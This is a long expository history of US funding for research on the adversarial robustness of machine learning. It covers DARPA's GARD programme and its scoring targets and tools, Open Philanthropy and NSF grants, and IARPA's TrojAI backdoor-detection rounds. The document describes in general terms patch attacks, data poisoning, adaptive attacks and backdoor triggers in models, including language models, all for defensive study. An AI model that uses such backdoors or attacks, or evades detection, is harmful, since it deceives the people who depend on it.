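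The DIBD of the noise defence depends on which standard defence it has to beat. The best adversarially trained model got 39.4% right under the same attack, which makes the DIBD 2.5, far below even the Phase 2 target of 10. A model the researchers had trained against attacks a hundred times weaker got 0.8% right, which makes the DIBD about 122. The same defence could therefore miss the Phase 3 target of 100 by a factor of 40 or beat it. Because 0.8% is so low, a few more correct answers from that model would also bring the DIBD below 100.

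The ratio becomes meaningless when the standard defence lowers accuracy. Under a single-step attack with the same limit of 0.01, the undefended model got 92.3% right, while one of the adversarially trained models got only 55.8%. The noise defence raised accuracy to 97.0%, but its DIBD is about −0.13 because B is smaller than P.

Video results are similar. In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel (2020) tested a network that sorts video clips into 101 kinds of human action. It got 76.9% of unaltered clips right and 7.2% under one attack. Adversarial training against that attack raised accuracy under it to 47.0%. For that attack, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 1.75. Across the five attacks they tried, this maximum ranges from about 1.2 to 5.5 when the standard defence has trained on the attack it faces, so targets of 10 and 100 were impossible in all five cases.

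The numbers 10 and 100 are best read as ambitions, because as pass marks they would mainly have rewarded teams that had a weak standard defence to beat. DARPA planned to weigh each score against the computing time and energy a defence used, the kinds of error it made, and the knowledge and number of queries the attacker needed. It noted that a team might exceed its target with a defence that needed too many resources to be practical.

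### What defence teams had to cover

DARPA required every team that built defences to work on still images and at least one of sound and video. It wanted image tests on the scale of ImageNet because much earlier work had used datasets too simple to test large systems. It required a second kind of input because real systems increasingly depend on other sensors, while nearly all published research concerned still images. The agency knew of no published attack or defence involving sound in the physical world.

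The tasks also went beyond image classification. Teams working on sound would start by classifying sounds and identifying speakers, then move on to predicting sounds and transcribing speech from a limited vocabulary. Teams working on video would identify objects and locate them in space. A team could defend against poisoning attacks, attacks on a trained model, or both. DARPA encouraged but did not require work on backdoors. Teams did have to measure the time and computing resources each method needed, because published attacks often assumed an attacker with unlimited resources.

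A team could also add one more kind of input, such as text, infrared images, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or data from a type of vision hardware modelled on nerve cells. Because text was only one of the options, a team could complete all four years without defending a model that processes text.

DARPA ruled out several subjects and usually explained why:

| Excluded | DARPA's stated reason |
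|---|---|
| Data theft, privacy and reconstructing training data from a model | GARD concerned attacks that make a model behave incorrectly |
| Game theory, AI strategy and agent models | These were broad problems that suited other programmes better |
| Attacks on government systems, and military datasets | GARD was basic research into machine learning under general conditions |
| Robustness to ordinary noise | An attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance |
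| Ordinary cybersecurity of systems that use machine learning | It was a better subject for work elsewhere |
| Methods that only detect attacks | Detection can help but doesn't fully solve the problem |
| New attacks invented by performers | None |

Most of these reasons amount to a division of labour. On privacy, Route Fifty reported that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, was looking for ways to protect people whose information appears in training data. According to the same report, DARPA had recommended game theory and AI strategy as possible sources of inspiration in its earlier notice. Within weeks, it excluded both as subjects in the February announcement, though teams could still use their methods if they showed that these helped with GARD's own problems.

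The ban on military datasets fitted DARPA's plans for publication. The agency expected teams to do fundamental research, which US policy leaves free to publish as far as possible. Teams working on real weapons or sensors might have needed DARPA's permission to publish. The ban probably made GARD more attractive to universities, but it also meant that a successful defence would still need testing on the systems the defence department uses.

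DARPA excluded work on detection only when a project did nothing more than detect attacks. It counted early detection as a form of defence, since a system that detects an attack can shut out further input.

### The ban on new attacks

DARPA told teams to use only published attacks, including any published during the programme. If these were too few for a team's research, the government would renegotiate the work. The agency may have thought that attacks were already so far ahead of defences that attack research needed no funding, which would follow from its account of an arms race.

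A fair test of a new defence often needs an adaptive attack, like those Athalye and colleagues built in 2018. DARPA allowed its testing team to adapt published attacks to new scenarios, such as the physical world, but didn't say how far a performer could adapt an attack before it counted as new.

Whether a defence passed could depend on that boundary. One defence in the speaker-identification study used a second network to clean up the sound before classification. Accuracy was 34.2% (a DFOM of 0.34) when the attacker had to approximate that network's gradient, and 4.1% (a DFOM of 0.04) when the attacker could compute it exactly. Only the first result was above the Phase 1 target of 0.3. Both attacks used published techniques, so a team could run them within the rules. Testing a defence that required a new attack technique would have been harder.

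In practice the ban wasn't absolute. Lo and Patel acknowledged GARD's support for their work on new video attacks, which multiplied pixel values where earlier attacks had added to them. DARPA later paid for attacks openly. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency told applicants that it would combine selected performers into an AI red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

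## GARD from 2019 to 2024: teams, tools and results

GARD changed managers shortly before its research began. DARPA's 2019 announcement named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager, but Bruce Draper, a computer-vision researcher from Colorado State University, ran the programme for most of its duration. In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative, Draper recalled that he took over after another manager, who had just started the project, had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. The website of the Pentagon's testing office still listed Draper as GARD's project lead in May 2022.

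"We must ensure machine learning is safe and incapable of being deceived," Siegelmann said at the launch, as quoted in The Sociable's *‘We paid little attention to vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms’*. Draper, however, told the Open Source Initiative that no defence was likely to stay perfect forever, since none ever had in ordinary cybersecurity. He wanted developers to build their systems around one shared set of tools, so that when a new attack appeared, somebody in the community could write a defence and everyone else could download it. Draper accepted the arms race that DARPA had complained of in 2019 and tried to help defenders respond faster.

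He also thought the government needed to pay because Silicon Valley had done too little work on defences, since most of its AI products weren't safety-critical. A film service loses little if someone tampers with its recommendations, but tampering with a car's brakes can kill people. Google and other companies had already paid for a good deal of research on attacks and defences, so his argument applies better to finished products than to research.

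Draper acknowledged that few real attacks had been seen. About two years into the programme, he told Federal News Network that MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, kept a public list of known cases. He said the list was short and most of the cases were mischief. His main commercial example, from the podcast, was a malware detector. By his account, malware writers worked out how to fool it as early as 2017 and then attacked the company's customers. GARD did not require its defence teams to work on anything like a malware detector.

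He told Federal News Network that earlier academic projects had mostly assumed an attacker who could edit a model's exact input, and that GARD had extended the work to stickers on real objects and to poisoned training data. Researchers had studied both before 2019, as the altered stop signs show, but DARPA made a physical test part of every phase. Draper wanted a defence to cope with any minor change to a sign, such as a sticker or a spatter of paint. Nobody could expect a model to see a sign that someone had chopped down, a case Gilmer and colleagues had raised in 2018.

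Draper expected to leave DARPA about half a year after the podcast. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (April 2024) cited another DARPA programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, on GARD's aims, but did not identify him as Draper's successor. The aims he gave were the original ones, to develop a theory of how learning systems fail and use it to build better defences.

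### The teams

Draper counted 13 performers in the Federal News Network interview and said in the podcast that he thought there were 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on new algorithms, and companies and MITRE did most of the testing. The table lists the organisations whose roles or awards DARPA or the teams made public.

| Organisation | Work | Stated award |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, with Georgia Tech | Defences for object detection in images and video | "Multimillion-dollar", over four years |
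| University of Maryland | Defences, mathematical guarantees and theory | $3.1 million over four years |
| Two Six Technologies | The Armory testbed | None |
| IBM | The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | None |
| MITRE | Datasets and test scenarios | None |
| Google Research | Tutorials and practice material | None |
| University of Chicago | Part of the group that produced the shared tools | None |

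Paper acknowledgements add other recipients, among them Lo and Patel.

The Maryland award is the most fully described. In *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, team leader Tom Goldstein set out three goals. The first was to improve practical defences against both altered inputs and poisoned training data. The second was to look for defences with certified guarantees, meaning a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't succeed. The third was to extend earlier theoretical work by Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson on why models are vulnerable.

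Goldstein also planned to study copyright detectors and stock-trading bots, and knew of no earlier security research on either. These were better targets than most in the field because people who upload pirated films or trade against a bot have an obvious reason to fool these systems. Gilmer and colleagues had urged researchers to look for attackers of this sort. DARPA's list of inputs began with cameras and microphones, but the Maryland project shows that a university team could choose its own problems.

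Intel was the prime contractor for its team with Georgia Tech. Intel said that in the first phase the partners would improve object detection through "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". An object detector finds the objects in a picture and labels each one. A defence of this kind checks whether the labels make sense together. If a sticker makes the detector label a tank as a school bus in one frame of a video, the detector may still label it a tank in the frames before and after, and the vehicle's visible parts and surroundings may also suggest a tank. The attacker then has to fool several checks at once. Intel's announcement included no test results.

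DARPA's 2019 plan called for one team to build the testbed and a separate government evaluator to devise the scenarios. Five organisations ended up sharing credit for the tools, and MITRE's role looks much like the evaluator's.

### What DARPA budgeted

DARPA explains its spending plans to Congress each year in volumes called justification books. GARD first appears in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the book for basic research. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), the applied-research book for computing from the same month, has no entry for it. The figures for the last two years come from DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, which drew on the later books.

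| Fiscal year | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | Budgeted, basic research |
| 2020 | $17.244 million | Requested, basic research |
| 2021 | Missing | |
| 2022 | Missing | |
| 2023 | Missing | |
| 2024 | $10 million | Requested |
| 2025 | $0 | Requested |

The table lacks the three middle years, when the programme was probably at its busiest, and most of its figures are requests, which Congress and DARPA can change. If the figure for each missing year fell between the 2020 and 2024 requests, GARD cost between $63 million and $85 million in total, though this is only a guess at the scale. By comparison, DefenseScoop reported that DARPA had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, its broader campaign of AI research.

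GARD was a medium-sized programme for DARPA. DARPA's 2020 request for GARD was about 8% of the $220.8 million for mathematics and computer science in its basic-research budget. Machine Common Sense, which tried to give computers everyday reasoning, was due to get $16.8 million that year. In its applied-research budget, DARPA asked for $26.1 million for research on AI systems that explain their decisions and $25.6 million for work on the safety of autonomous machines.

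An equal split of the 2020 request among 13 performers would have given each about $1.3 million. Maryland's award averaged $775,000 a year, which is large for a university group but small compared with the computing budgets of the companies that had led the field until then.

DARPA's plans for the money match the later announcement fairly well. It planned to identify the causes of vulnerability and develop ways to measure robustness in 2019, then work on defences and a testbed in 2020, using "challenge problems, attack simulation, and open competitions". The budget entry also traces GARD to difficulties in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier DARPA programme, and in one sentence uses the name "RAIAD", presumably a leftover working title.

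### How Armory tests a defence

GARD's most visible product was software. On 21 December 2021, about halfway through the programme, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's testbed, toolbox, dataset and training material. DARPA did not mention the open competitions in the announcement.

Armory, the testbed, lets a researcher run the same attack on different defences under the same conditions. The researcher picks a scenario, which combines a task with suitable data, and supplies a model with its defence. Armory then attacks the model, using attack programs from ART and, where needed, data and scenarios from MITRE. The researcher can alter the scenario and repeat the test to see whether the defence still works. DARPA had noticed that developers often expected a defence to work against many attacks, then found that a slight variation defeated it.

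A GARD score requires several of these tests, because it compares the new defence with an undefended model and a standard defence. Every team can use the same attack code, so a difference between two scores is less likely to come from one team programming the attack badly.

ART is a library for the programming language Python, and it covers more than GARD did. It deals with four kinds of threat:

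- evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model
- poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data
- extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers
- inference, in which an attacker learns about the data used in training

DARPA had excluded data theft and privacy from the research it would fund, so the last two were largely outside the programme's aims. ART included them anyway because it had begun as a separate project for sharing code between academics. DARPA paid to expand it with datasets and evaluation methods, and hoped to make it the "definitive standard".

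Draper intended ART for developers, who could try out attacks and add defences while they built a system. Armory was for staff who test systems, including those bought from someone else, before an organisation relies on them. He hoped regulators and insurers would also benefit, because a defence usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and nobody could set sensible rules without measuring both that loss and the protection gained. By 2023 the Linux Foundation's organisation for AI projects had promoted ART to "graduated" status, which Draper attributed to its level of activity and growing number of users.

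DARPA described the Armory testbed as a way to test defences against known attacks. A good evaluation still required someone to study each defence and design an adaptive attack for it.

### Photographs of patches and defences built to fail

APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical attacks. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places where a camera will see it. Unlike the faint noise on the panda picture, a patch can be easy to see, but it covers only part of the scene. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, explained the military concern at an event held by CSIS, a Washington research institute (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). A sticker might make a detector miss an object or label a tank as a school bus.

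Physical attacks are hard to study because the printer, light, distance and camera angle all affect the result, so groups can't easily repeat each other's experiments. APRICOT is a shared set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, which lets groups compare their defences on the same pictures. DARPA said the dataset also let users project objects in three dimensions, which would make it easier to recreate a physical attack.

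Because the set of photographs is fixed, however, its makers had to design the patches before they knew which defences people would test on them. A high score therefore shows only that a defence resists those patches, because an attacker who knew about the defence could print a more effective patch. The Tsinghua team's winning entry in Google's 2017 contest had failed in this way.

Google Research contributed its Self-Study repository to address this weakness. It contains what DARPA called "test dummies", defences based on common ideas that experts already know how to break. Researchers practise by trying to find out why each one fails, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did with published defences in 2018. DARPA had barred performers from inventing new attacks, but the programme still needed people who could attack a defence properly, and the repository was a cheap way to train them.

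Draper said he had taken this openness from cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them. Cryptography also has a strong theory, so a cryptographer can say how much security a longer key provides. "We don't have that equivalent yet," Draper said of AI defences in 2023, when GARD had about a year left. He added that the practice was ahead of the theory and that the mathematics still had "a long way to go". A theory of what makes a learning system defensible had been the first of GARD's objectives.

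### Did the defences meet DARPA's targets?

DARPA's programme page describes GARD's tools but gives no score for any team in any phase. The Pentagon testing office's entry repeats that description. DARPA could have published the four accuracies behind each score without revealing anything about military systems, since GARD's teams used no military datasets.

The best-known official assessment came from Turek on 27 March 2024, when he said that GARD "has built state-of-the-art defenses against" both physical attacks and noise patterns. He gave no figures and named no particular defence, but said that DARPA had created new algorithms, some of them with researchers at Google.

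His claim may well be true, but a state-of-the-art defence only has to beat the others, and in image robustness the others were weak. One leading defence from 2023 classified 70.69% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If an undefended model gets about 95% of clean pictures right and no attacked ones, that defence recovers about 74% of the lost accuracy. This would meet DARPA's Phase 2 target of 70% but fall far short of the final target of 95%. The defence's score comes from a public benchmark, and GARD's own tests may have been easier or harder.

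Individual results connected with GARD are just as mixed. In the speaker-identification study, which used a task from one of GARD's evaluations, added noise recovered 98% of the lost accuracy under one attack. A second network that cleaned up each recording recovered only 4% once the attacker could compute its effect exactly. Lo and Patel's adversarially trained video network recovered 57%, between the targets for the first and second phases. That result slightly overstates the defence's strength because the researchers trained the network on the same attack they used to test it. Adversarial training was also an existing method, so the figure indicates how difficult the task was but doesn't measure any new defence from GARD.

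Three results are too few to judge a programme with 13 performers, but the wide differences between them show why "state of the art" is a poor substitute for a score. The tools were the only output that outsiders could check. In 2019 DARPA had promised a public testbed, which it delivered.

### The handover to the Pentagon's AI office

GARD's last task was to get its products into use. Turek announced that DARPA had given some tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to spread AI across the armed forces. He did not say which ones. The CDAO was a sensible recipient because it could share them with every part of the defence department. The office's predecessor had already taken over another DARPA programme's software for detecting faked images and video.

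The office still had to work on the tools it received, which Turek said it could customise for the department's needs. Draper had wanted the armed forces to test every AI system for these weaknesses before using it, especially the many systems they buy from outside suppliers. Turek confirmed that the CDAO had received the tools, but that is much less than using them routinely when buying weapons or sensors.

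DARPA introduced GARD in February 2019 (DARPA, 2019), but press reports of the handover confused the programme's dates. ClearanceJobs wrote that DARPA had announced it in January 2022, and The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’* presented it as new in April 2024. The January date probably comes from coverage of the software release, such as Air & Space Forces Magazine's interview with Draper that month, *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. The mistake makes GARD look like a recent response to the boom in language models, but DARPA had designed it around images, sound and video and was already closing it.

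DARPA never meant to maintain the tools itself. Draper said its practice was to make an impact in an area, leave behind something that could sustain itself, and move on. He expected IBM to keep developing ART after 2024 and Two Six to keep developing Armory, with volunteers around the world contributing to both. Turek thought that companies with their own reasons to support a product could save the Pentagon maintenance costs, and that the same product might also protect civilian systems.

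The arrangement was risky because testing software quickly loses its value if nobody adds new attacks, and from 2025 GARD had no money to pay for them. IBM had started ART before DARPA became involved and probably had its own uses for it. Armory was a product of the programme, so it depended more on Two Six finding other customers or funds. Draper's expectations date from 2023, so they don't show that either company still maintains its tool in 2026. Draper left open the possibility that DARPA would return if the community neglected a critical problem. Within two years, DARPA was recruiting teams for a new programme on attacks against military AI, which Bastian (2025) presented to prospective applicants in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

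## Foundations, other agencies and companies, 2018 to 2023

Good Ventures, the private foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid many of the field's best-known academics to study robustness and left them largely free to choose how. Over the same years, DARPA tied its money to scores, quarterly reports and monthly calls. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advised Good Ventures on where to give and made the robustness grants as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

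Open Philanthropy's early grant to the Stanford professor Percy Liang shows how loose the terms could be. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes an award of $1,337,600 in May 2017 to support Liang and three graduate students for four years. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work, and robustness to attacks was one of four topics he might pursue. The foundation's staff disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but they preferred to keep the agenda open and continue the discussion. They planned to check in about every six months and to decide at the end whether to renew the grant, based partly on how well the project had brought students into AI safety.

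Most of the grants specifically for robustness came in 2021.

| Recipient | Institution | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 2021 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | 2021 |
| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | $590,000 | 2021 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 2021 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | 2021 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 |
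| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 2021 |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 |
| Matthias Hein | University of Tübingen | $300,000 | 2021 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State University | $200,000 | August 2022 |
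| Matthias Bethge | University of Tübingen | $575,000 | By 2023 |
| Aditi Raghunathan, later grant | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | By 2023 |
| Cihang Xie, later grant | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | By 2023 |

The 16 grants of 2021 total $6.6 million, with the ten largest making up about $5.0 million. That total is less than two-fifths of what DARPA requested for GARD in 2020.

More than half of the $5.0 million went to one circle of researchers. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two colleagues, and Santurkar had been Mądry's doctoral student. Among the other recipients, Wagner had helped to break the defences of 2018, and Kolter had helped to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Open Philanthropy mostly funded researchers with a record in the field, though it described Schmidt's award and several others as support for early-career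 research.

Most of the grants were small. An award of $330,000 over three years comes to $110,000 a year, compared with $775,000 a year for Maryland's GARD team. Xie's later grant of $114,000 was meant to cover salaries and other costs for two graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy. Some of the money was also spent slowly. Xiao still had $180,707 of his $200,000 when he left for the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to a March 2024 update to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, and he took the unspent money with him.

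The foundation spent more on projects that covered robustness among other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave $1,145,000 to Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar at Berkeley for work on generative models, robustness and interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for research on robustness and on teaching machines human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The foundation also gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where Gary McGraw planned to classify known attacks and analyse the risks of whole systems. It hoped the grant would advance machine-learning security, a broader aim than raising robust accuracy.

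### Why a foundation worried about advanced AI paid for image robustness

Open Philanthropy gave its clearest reasons in 2018, when it gave Stanford $100,000 for Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It wrote that machine-learning security "probes worst-case performance of learned models", which it considered a promising way to make sure that a model does the right thing in general, including in untested situations. It also thought highly of Tramèr and wanted to give the field "a small nudge" towards subjects relevant to AI safety.

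Catherine Olsson was an investigator on many of the 2021 grants, often with Daniel Dewey or Nick Beckstead. She had announced Google's bird-or-bicycle contest with Tom Brown in 2018 and had also worked at OpenAI. She worried mainly about accidents. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, reported that she imagined companies using AI systems as virtual staff and putting them in charge of important business or policy decisions. She feared that if such a system put its full intelligence behind a bad mistake, people might be unable to stop the damage from spreading.

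No attacker appears in that story, so it may seem odd to prepare for it by studying attacks. The usual explanation in AI safety is that a capable system can play the attacker's part itself. Suppose it chooses among many plans, using a learned model to estimate how good each one is:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\ \big[\,v(a)+e(a)\,\big]$$

Here v(a) is the true value of plan a and e(a) is the model's error. The search favours both good plans and plans that the model overrates. If a million plans were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen plan would on average be overrated by nearly five standard deviations. A model can therefore be accurate on typical plans but badly wrong about the one the system picks. An attack on an image classifier similarly searches many possible pictures for one that the classifier gets wrong.

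Images were a practical way to study this problem because researchers could define the worst case exactly, measure it and repeat one another's experiments. They couldn't do that with an advanced system that didn't yet exist. OpenAI had made a similar case in a post about adversarial examples, arguing that even simple modern algorithms could already behave in ways their designers didn't intend, so studying them offered "some traction on AI safety".

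The grants were also a way to recruit researchers. When Open Philanthropy began work on AI safety in 2015, few other donors were interested and the field was small. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that the foundation was unsure which projects would help, so it paid for academic research and training and let people follow their own ideas, including many who disagreed with one another. Robustness was probably one of the easiest safety subjects to expand, because it already had able students and a place at the leading conferences, and professors could take the money without accepting the foundation's views about advanced AI.

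### Do small changes to pictures matter for advanced systems?

Olsson knew that much of the research had a weak practical justification. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), she introduced an audience interested in AI safety to her essay distinguishing unsolved research problems from real-world threats. She thought that experts usually understood the difference but that journalists and policy staff often missed it. Researchers can think a model's failure on images with a single altered pixel is worth explaining without believing that criminals will make such images.

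This reply addresses Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers, but it leaves open whether the puzzle is useful. Olsson acknowledged this in the same post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, writing that much remained to be said about which approaches would yield lasting insights and which were dead ends. Readers pressed her on both points. One suspected that researchers presented their work as a defence against real threats because they thought reviewers required it. Readers also asked what connected small changes to pictures with AI safety, beyond "general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning".

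The background attack that Gilmer and colleagues had used on Mądry's MNIST model already gave the objection some support. Open Philanthropy funded further work on the problem with one of its smallest payments, $2,351 for the computing costs of Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai. They were studying "unforeseen adversaries", attacks that a model had not been trained on. In 2019 Kang, Sun, Steinhardt and two other colleagues published tests on ImageNet with new kinds of attack, including ones that added artificial fog or snow. They found that a model's score against the usual small changes poorly predicted its performance against the other attacks.

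This finding complicates the foundation's argument, because an advanced system's mistakes won't be limited to inputs within a set perturbation bound. A method that works only within a bound chosen in advance solves a measurable problem but doesn't address most of the mistakes that matter.

The broader claim, that skill on ordinary inputs doesn't prevent disastrous failures on inputs an attacker chooses, has held up much better. Adam Gleave, a Berkeley doctoral student whom Open Philanthropy named as an AI Fellow in 2022, studied attacks on agents that learn by trial and error. Gleave, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could easily beat it. It steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. The attack used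 only legal moves and had no perturbation bound.

Nicholas Carlini later made much the same distinction in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI. He said of a well-known altered picture that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but he thought it pointed to something fundamental about how easily someone can make a learning system perform arbitrarily badly. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy had good reason to pay for research on worst cases, but less reason to expect that better scores within the 8/255 limit would carry over to advanced systems.

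### What the grants bought

Two papers from Liang's group credit Open Philanthropy. In 2018 Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a defence with a certified guarantee, which no better attack within the stated bound could undo. For each picture x, they computed a number U(x) that satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[f_{\text{wrong}}(x+\delta)-f_{\text{right}}(x+\delta)\big]\ \le\ U(x)$$

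The bracketed term is a wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score after the attacker has made the change δ. U(x) is an upper bound on that difference across all permitted changes. If U(x) is below zero for every wrong answer, no permitted change can fool the network. The researchers trained the network to make U(x) small. On MNIST, they proved that no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could push the error rate above 35%. The guarantee covered only a network with a single hidden layer, on the field's easiest dataset.

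The other paper, from 2019, was more useful in practice. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues had calculated that a robust model may need many more examples than an ordinary one. In their simplest model, one labelled example was enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grew roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Yair Carmon, Raghunathan, Schmidt, Liang and John Duchi showed that many of those examples did not need human labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 extra pictures from the internet, and then trained a robust model on all the pictures. This works because much of robustness is giving the same answer to a picture and its near-copies, which a model can learn even when some of its labels are wrong. The method beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

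Tramèr's most influential work of the period was breaking other researchers' defences. In 2020 he, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke 13 that had appeared at leading conferences, most of which their inventors had already tried to test with adaptive attacks. Three of the four received money from the foundation at some point. DARPA had barred its own teams from inventing attacks, so a more permissive funder could support this work more easily.

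The freedom the foundation gave researchers also let them move to subjects other than small changes to pictures. At Stanford, Tsipras studied how language models learn a new task from examples in their instructions, and Santurkar compared the opinions in the models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. Mądry went to OpenAI in 2023, and Kolter joined its board the following year. Tramèr spent a year at Google Brain and then started a research group at ETH Zurich. Olsson left for Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety.

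In 2025 a programme set up by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, funded Kolter to study why attacks made for one AI model often work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Szegedy and colleagues had reported that effect in 2013.

Raghunathan is Open Philanthropy's best example if its aim was to build a supply of researchers. She was Liang's student while he held his grant, won one of the foundation's fellowships, and received its support again as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. After she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, the foundation gave her another $343,235 for research on adversarial examples. She would probably have had a successful career without this support, so her case is as much evidence of the foundation's ability to identify talent as of the effect of its money.

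### The National Science Foundation

NSF made a larger single commitment in 2018, three years before the foundation's main round. It awarded about $10 million over five years for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Patrick McDaniel at Pennsylvania State University. Stanford, Berkeley, the University of California San Diego and the universities of Virginia and Wisconsin-Madison also took part.

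The centre had three lines of work: attacks on trained models, attacks on training data, and wider abuses of machine learning such as fake content. It also studied the theft of models, which DARPA left out of GARD. NSF wanted mathematically sound ways to measure robustness but set no target like DARPA's 0.95. The centre's researchers could study the limits and costs of attacks as well as defences. The award supported a group of universities for long enough to train doctoral students, much as the Liang grant did, though the centre's researchers had to compete for it.

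NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals posted on 27 February, names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners and sets deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to distribute to researchers, about as much as the foundation's ten largest robustness grants of 2021 combined. The foundation gained larger scale and the use of NSF's network of reviewers, but gave up much of its usual freedom to choose people it knew.

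NSF said the programme sought systems that researchers could show to be safe "with high levels of confidence", that could cope with extreme events, and that people could monitor for abnormal behaviour. It would not fund projects that made systems safer mainly by making them more accurate at ordinary tasks, which excluded general machine-learning work relabelled as safety research. An image defence could qualify, but it had to compete with very different proposals.

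Later that year, NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million across 11 projects. The average award was about $1 million, three times a typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant. The projects ExecutiveGov highlighted were about safety-aware learning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One of them combined reinforcement learning with perception and a formal statement of what the system should do. These projects were closer to Olsson's worry about machines that make decisions than most CIFAR-10 research. NSF has since archived the programme.

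### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors, a subject that GARD had made optional. An organisation that downloads or buys a trained model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on, and ordinary tests won't set off a hidden trigger. IARPA wanted software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor. The agency does not publish its programme budgets, so TrojAI's cost can't be compared with GARD's.

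TrojAI ran as a series of test rounds, and NIST operated the public leaderboard. For each round, the organisers trained hundreds of models and put backdoors in about half of them. Teams used some of these models, labelled as backdoored or clean, to develop detectors, then submitted the detectors for testing on models they had never seen. The models in the early rounds classified invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. Later rounds added models that process text, detect objects or play simple games, and eventually large language models.

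If a detector gives model i a probability pᵢ of containing a backdoor, and yᵢ is 1 when there is one and 0 when there isn't, its main score is

$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A lower score is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, about 0.35. A detector could reach it by giving the right answer every time with 71% confidence. Confident wrong answers are penalised heavily, and a 1% estimate for a model that does have a backdoor adds 4.6 to the sum. This penalty is appropriate because an analyst who trusts a clean report may use the model. Unlike some of GARD's targets, this one could be reached in every round, because it didn't depend on the weakness of another defence.

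One of the two kinds of backdoor detector that became prominent tries to reconstruct the trigger. It takes clean pictures and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give them all the same wrong answer. A model with a backdoor often has one answer that an unusually small patch can produce. But the search is slow and depends on a guess about what sort of trigger the attacker used. A search for patches may miss a trigger that changes the colours of the whole picture. Clean models also have natural weaknesses that small patterns can exploit, so ordinary adversarial examples can cause false alarms.

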